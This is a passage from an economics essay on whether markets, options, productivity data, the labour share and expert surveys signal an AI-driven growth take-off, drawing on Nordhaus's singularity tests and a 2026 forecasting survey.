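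The fall in the whole market is easier to explain without a large change in beliefs. If the scenario would cost shareholders 38% and nothing else changed, a 1.7% fall implies that its probability rose by about 4.5 percentage points. The actual rise may be smaller, since tariffs probably explain part of the fall. The essay contained a story but no new data, so prices may have moved because many traders were thinking about the same danger on the same morning. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that week accusing the essay of ignoring basic macroeconomics.

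The episode fits Chen's model badly. In that model, a greater fear of losing wages to AI raises the price of all shares, and of AI shares most. When the yearly chance of a breakthrough rises from 0.5% to 1%, non-AI shares gain about 20%. On the day after the essay, only 27% of stocks rose. But shares are good insurance against losing wages only if companies keep their profits. Chen assumes that total output jumps when AI displaces workers, whereas the essay describes a slump in which companies lose their customers.

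### Anthropic's listing

Until November 2026, most investors could not buy shares in the leading AI laboratories directly. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November. The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The company's value therefore rose from under $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in less than two weeks.

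Long-term real yields can't explain that rise, because the 30-year TIPS yield went up slightly over those days, which should have lowered the price a little. Investors may have become more hopeful about Anthropic's profits, or more willing to take risks. The offering covered only about 5% of the company, so a small group of eager buyers could also have raised the price a lot.

A value of $2.2 trillion doesn't require transformative AI. If buyers want a return of 10% a year and expect the company to be worth 25 times its annual profit in ten years, it would have to be worth about $5.7 trillion in 2036 and earn about $230 billion a year, which is 0.7% of current American output. If buyers want 15%, the profit would have to be about $360 billion. Only a very successful company could earn that much, but it could do so in an economy growing at 2% a year. In an economy growing at 30% a year, the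 same profit would be a very small share of output.

The listing also offers a test of Chen's explanation for high AI share prices. The household in the model can't buy private stakes in AI laboratories, so it should pay less for substitutes such as Nvidia once those stakes are on sale. The effect would be hard to detect because investors knew about the listing in advance and AI shares were already volatile that autumn. Selling 5% of one laboratory also leaves nearly all private stakes unavailable to public investors.

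An overpriced company can still be part of a real boom, as in Caballero's model.

### What share options could show

Today's share price may barely respond to expected growth, but the price in five years should respond a lot. In the example with γ at 1, shares cost 25 times their dividends at any growth rate, so after five years of 30% growth, both the dividends and the share price would be 3.7 times as large. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price on a future date, so its value depends on how high the asset's price might be by then.

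An investor can combine two options to bet on an extreme outcome. Suppose, using invented prices, that a five-year option to buy the S&P 500 at 12,000 costs $100 and one to buy it at 13,000 costs $70. An investor who buys the first and sells the second pays $30. The pair pays $1,000 if the index ends above 13,000 and nothing if it ends below 12,000. The investor is therefore paying about 3 cents for each dollar they would receive if the index rose above 13,000.

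The 3-cent price depends on both the chance of the payout and how much people would value the dollar when they received it. If growth is 2% and γ is 1, the price implies a chance of about 3.5%. If the index would rise that far only in a boom with 30% growth, the same price implies a chance of about 12%, or about 43% if γ is 2. Treating option prices as probabilities therefore makes booms look less likely than investors think they are, and slumps more likely.

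Option prices could still put useful limits on what investors expect. If five-year call options on a stock index cost almost nothing at very high strike prices, investors could hardly be expecting a boom that also enriches shareholders by then, unless γ were high. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for transformative AI. Options are available only for a limited range of strike prices, and few people trade those at the extremes, so their prices are imprecise. *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) studies what can be learned about crashes from such limited data, but a similar analysis of very large gains would be more relevant to AI.

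Large individual bets are less informative than prices. In October 2025, when the S&P 500 was around 6,900, a trader spent $20.9 million on options that would pay off if it passed 9,000 by December 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Bets $21 Million on a 30% S&P 500 Rally* (2025). The trader may have expected an AI boom or been hedging another position against a sharp rise in share prices. Options on the index also pay out in dollars, so high inflation could push it past a given level without real growth. They would pay nothing if humanity went extinct. Listed S&P 500 options expire at most about five years ahead, so expectations of a boom starting in the late 2030s would barely affect their price.

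## What productivity, the labour share and growth forecasts reveal

Bond and share prices depend on what investors expect. Official statistics on output, hours and pay cover what has already happened, so they can show whether an AI take-off has begun but not whether anyone expects one. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2021) worked out which statistics to watch. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which economic growth passes 20% a year, somewhat below the usual benchmark of 30% for transformative AI.

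### How growth could run away

Companies in Nordhaus's model use labour, which hardly grows, and information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of capital to labour when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If it is below 1, companies can't do much with extra computers unless they also have extra workers, so capital's share of income shrinks as computers get cheaper, and growth slows. If it is above 1, companies buy so many more computers that capital's share keeps rising.

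A higher capital share makes growth faster because companies can produce more capital but not more people. Suppose the workforce is constant, capital improves by $h$ a year, and capital earns a fixed share α (alpha) of income. If capital grows as fast as output, growth settles at

$$g = \frac{\alpha h}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $h$ at 10%, growth is 2.5% a year if capital's share is 20%, 10% if it is 50%, and 30% if it is 75%. As the share approaches 100%, growth rises without limit, because machines then make more machines without workers.

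Nordhaus simulated the model with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year. Growth took about 70 years to explode, and it passed 20% when capital's share reached about 80%. Wages also grew faster and faster even though workers received a tiny share of output, because output grew so much. A falling labour share therefore doesn't have to make workers poorer, although it does in Maresca's model, where people save out of fear.

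The model led to six tests, which Nordhaus applied to American data up to about 2015.

| What to watch | Sign of an approaching take-off | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | Above 1 | About 1, too imprecise to tell |
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slower than in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income | Rises | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960, then flat |
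| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises | Rising, but far from dominant |
| Productivity gains that official data miss | Grow | No sign of them |

Only the capital share and the information capital share pointed towards a take-off. When Nordhaus extrapolated their trends, they took about a century or longer to reach the critical level.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of the tests every month and adds others, such as real interest rates and electricity use. On 1 July 2026 the lab rated the evidence for a transformation as strong on two of the twelve indicators, mild on four and neutral on six, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

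Even the two strong ratings don't mean that anything has sped up. The Stanford team estimates how far each indicator would normally stray from its 2010 level. It rates a value above 80% of that range as mild evidence and one above 95% as strong evidence. An indicator that was already rising before 2019 and kept rising will score highly. That is true of both indicators rated strong, which are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve indicators would pass the 80% line.

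### Productivity in 2026

US output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). One good quarter is weak evidence of a trend because quarterly growth is volatile. In the wider business sector, productivity fell at a 1.0% annual rate in early 2025 and rose at a 5.2% rate two quarters later. Revisions are also large, with the figure for the second quarter of 2026 already raised from 1.4% to 2.1%.

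Over the full year to the third quarter, nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). This equals the average since 1947 reported in the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour is nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the old pace. AI may have contributed, but this period starts three years before ChatGPT, and 1.5% was low by historical standards. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no break in labour productivity or in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra hours and extra capital don't explain.

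Growth of 30% a year would be obvious even in noisy data, because it would raise output by about 7% in a single quarter, as much as productivity growth at the current pace adds in three years. The statistics therefore rule out a take-off that has already started, but they can't show whether a few strong quarters reflect a small boost from AI or chance.

### Why productivity can lag behind the technology

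Productivity may stay flat, or even fall, for years after a useful technology arrives, a pattern Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. To use a new technology well, companies have to retrain people, redesign jobs and reorganise their data. This work is an investment, but national accounts mostly treat it as an ordinary cost, so statisticians count the hours that go into it but not the result.

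Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million of goods a year, and five employees spend a year reorganising the company around AI. Output drops to $9.5 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The next year all 100 return to their usual work, AI makes them 10% more productive, and output is $11 million. Measured productivity rises by almost 16%, though AI added only 10%.

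The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude from the 2026 figures that AI is useless, but it can hide only a limited amount of growth. If true output grew by 30% in a year and measured output by 2%, more than a fifth of true output would be missing from the accounts. After three such years, more than half would be missing. If companies put that much of their effort into retraining and reorganising, customers would notice shortages in the shops.

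### Data centres raise GDP first

Building infrastructure for AI can speed up economic growth before anyone uses AI productively. GDP includes the full cost of a new data centre but subtracts imports. If a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers, the project adds $4 billion to American GDP. It also adds builders' hours, so output per hour may hardly change until the data centre has customers.

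By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest spenders plan to increase their spending in 2026 by an amount equal to about 1.2% of American output. If all of that increase took place in the United States and imports made up half of it, it would add about 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2026. It would add 0.9 points if imports made up a quarter, and 0.3 if they made up three quarters. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the data centres are abroad and part of the money went on higher chip prices instead of more chips.

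This boost depends on how much spending increases each year, not on its level. If the companies spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, data-centre building would add nothing to growth that year, and if they spent less, it would reduce growth. Growth of 3% in 2026 because of construction is therefore weak evidence about growth in 2030.

### The record-low labour share

In the 2026 data, the labour share, the part of business output that goes to workers as pay, was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Profits and other capital income took the remaining 47%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported a record low of 53.8% for the end of 2025. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would take another 70 years to reach 80%, which puts the take-off in the late 2090s, almost the same date as the old data gave.

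The share fell much faster than that in 2026, but inflation can explain most of the drop. The labour share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output. In 2025, when companies were already using AI widely, unit labour costs rose by 2.2% and prices by 2.4%, so the share hardly changed. In the second quarter of 2026, according to the first estimates, costs rose at an annual rate of 1.3% and prices at 7.0%, which lowers the labour share by about 0.7 percentage points in three months. If prices had risen at their 2025 pace, the fall would have been under 0.2 points.

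Such a price surge is consistent with the war with Iran, which raised the income of American oil and gas producers, and with the shortage of memory chips. Wages usually catch up with prices, so part of the fall may reverse. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, hours worked should also have fallen, but they rose slightly in all three quarters.

A low labour share should also lower interest rates, because it shifts income towards richer people, who save more of what they earn. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard found that the wage share and estimates of the neutral rate have moved closely together, according to Reuters columnist Mike Dolan. Perkins concluded that bond yields probably won't stay high permanently unless the wage share recovers. In 2026 the labour share fell to a record low while real yields rose. Either the link no longer holds, or something such as government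 borrowing or the data-centre boom has outweighed it.

### Machines that build machines

Nordhaus expected capital to grow ever faster than output as a take-off approached, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab left this test out because the ratio could move either way. Some arithmetic shows why. If an economy invests a share $s$ of its output and capital wears out at rate $d$, steady growth at rate $g$ implies

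$$\frac{K}{Y} = \frac{s}{g+d},$$

where $K$ is capital and $Y$ is output. With investment at 20% of output and wear at 5%, capital is worth 2.9 years of output when growth is 2%, but only 0.6 years when growth is 30%. To keep the ratio at 2.9, people would have to invest everything they produced. Explosive growth must therefore make capital more productive, and the ratio would fall. Nordhaus used a measure that adjusts for quality, so that a computer twice as fast counts as two computers, and this can rise for a while even as the ordinary ratio falls.

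The ratio also moves too slowly to be much use as a warning. All the extra AI investment of 2026, about 1.2% of output, raises it by only 0.01.

The Stanford team uses a better measure of the feedback that Nordhaus described. It calculates how much of each dollar that customers spend on electronics goes to owners of capital and how much goes to workers, including those at every supplier. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be building machines without human labour. In July 2026 this share was flat or falling slightly. Capital's rising share in the whole economy therefore hasn't come from more automated production of electronics, where a take-off would most need automation.

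The evidence from information capital is more mixed. Computers and similar equipment have regained the share of business equipment they last held in the early 2000s. They first reached that level during the internet boom, and no take-off followed. The Stanford measure also values equipment at current prices, so a shortage that makes chips more expensive can raise the share without adding computing power.

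### What economists and AI specialists expect

Surveys ask people directly for the beliefs that economists otherwise have to infer from prices. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters (forecasters with an excellent record) and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Halperin, who helped start the debate about interest rates, is a co-author.

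Respondents first predicted American GDP growth given everything they believed about the future, then predicted it again assuming "rapid" AI progress. In that scenario, AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, do years of research in days or months, and can control robots in any home or factory. The table gives median forecasts of average yearly growth over the five years up to each date.

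| Group | Number | 2030 | 2030, rapid AI | 2050 | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 52 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Government agencies and private forecasters typically project 2.0% growth in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The economists' forecasts are therefore higher, but by less than a percentage point.

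The forecasts for rapid progress are more surprising. On average the economists gave that scenario a 14% chance, but even if it happened, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was only 3.5%, and they put the chance of growth above about 7% at one in ten. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies. The historical trend depends on the starting date, however. Davidson (2021) pointed out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth per person in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years, but growth in world output has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years.

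The experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. News of better models would therefore change their growth forecasts modestly. If every economist in the survey became certain of rapid progress, the median growth forecast for 2050 would rise by only about one percentage point.

Published models of AI's effect differ even more. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise annual total factor productivity growth by about 0.07 percentage points, and an OECD estimate that it will raise annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries most exposed to AI. At the other extreme, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not if companies develop AI that can broadly replace human labour.

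The survey has clear limits. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the questionnaire, which took about eight hours. Only two of the 69 economists were from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Prizes went to the best-argued answers, so respondents had no financial reason to be accurate. The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the answers to show the full range of opinion, although some AI specialists had predicted much more. So the published figures can't show how many respondents expect 30% growth.

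Some prominent economists sound much more alarmed. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates and others warned that AI could bring a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The warning is consistent with the survey, since a person can think such a change unlikely and still want governments to prepare for it. But it suggests that a median forecast of 2.5% leaves out much of what worries economists.

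Forecasting sites such as Metaculus cover more extreme outcomes, but they pay nothing for accuracy. In the interview *Basil Halperin*, Halperin stressed to Benzell and Fradkin that these sites are not markets and give people little reason to keep their forecasts up to date. He regularly looks for a real-money market on whether growth will reach 5% or 10% by some year, but has not found one. The best available substitute was a bet on the exchange Kalshi about whether an AI would pass a demanding conversation test by 2030, which does not cover the economy.

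### Comparing the forecasts with bond yields

The survey forecasts fit the bond market well. If investors used to expect the official long-run growth rate of 1.7% and now expect 2.5%, as the economists do, the Ramsey rule with γ at 1 implies a rise of 0.8 points in the real interest rate. The average historical response in Chow and colleagues' data implies a rise of about 0.4 points. The 30-year real yield has risen by 1.7 points since the end of 2022, so this modest improvement in expected growth could account for between a quarter and a half of the increase. But the researchers ran the survey only once, so it can't show whether expectations improved over those years.

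The possibility of rapid AI progress would barely affect bond yields if investors agreed with the economists. A 14% chance that growth will be one percentage point faster for thirty years adds only about 0.1 percentage points to a 30-year yield, about as much as it moves in an ordinary day or two of trading.

The survey also casts doubt on Chow and colleagues' assumption that very capable AI would bring explosive growth. The economists surveyed see a real chance of such AI by 2030 but reject the idea that it would cause explosive growth. A pension fund manager who shares their view would buy 30-year bonds at today's yields even if certain that AI will outperform people at most tasks within five years.

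Investors are rarely surveyed on such questions. In a Bank of America poll that Dolan cites, more than 60% of fund managers expected the 30-year Treasury yield to pass 6% within a year, and only 4% expected a severe downturn. They evidently expected strong growth, high inflation or heavy borrowing, but the poll doesn't show which.

### Which figures would move first

The indicators differ greatly in how much warning they would give. The table shows when each would probably move if a take-off were coming.

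| Indicator | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Growth forecasts | Before | People can revise them as soon as they learn something new |
| Data-centre investment | Before | Companies need the computers first |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Before | It follows investment, with a delay |
| Electricity generation | Shortly before, and during | Data centres need power from the day they open |
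| Capital's share in electronics | Shortly before | Growth can't run away until machines build machines |
| Labour share | Decades before if automation is gradual, during if it is sudden | Pay falls behind output as AI takes over tasks |
| Productivity | Possible dip before, rise during | Companies reorganise first and benefit later |
| Capital relative to output | Possible rise before, fall during | Building comes first, then each machine produces more |
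| GDP growth | During | It defines the take-off |
| Value of free or entirely new products | After, if at all | Statisticians are slow to include it |

Investment has risen sharply in 2026, and electricity generation was growing slightly faster than usual in July. Both would also happen in an ordinary technology boom. A rise in capital's share of income in electronics would be harder to attribute to an ordinary boom, since no past boom has removed workers from the whole supply chain. But it might give little warning, because companies might automate the supply chain only shortly before growth took off.

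Official figures would then confirm the take-off quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first productivity figures for July to September on 5 November, five weeks after the quarter ended. An economy growing 30% a year would grow by nearly 3% in those five weeks.
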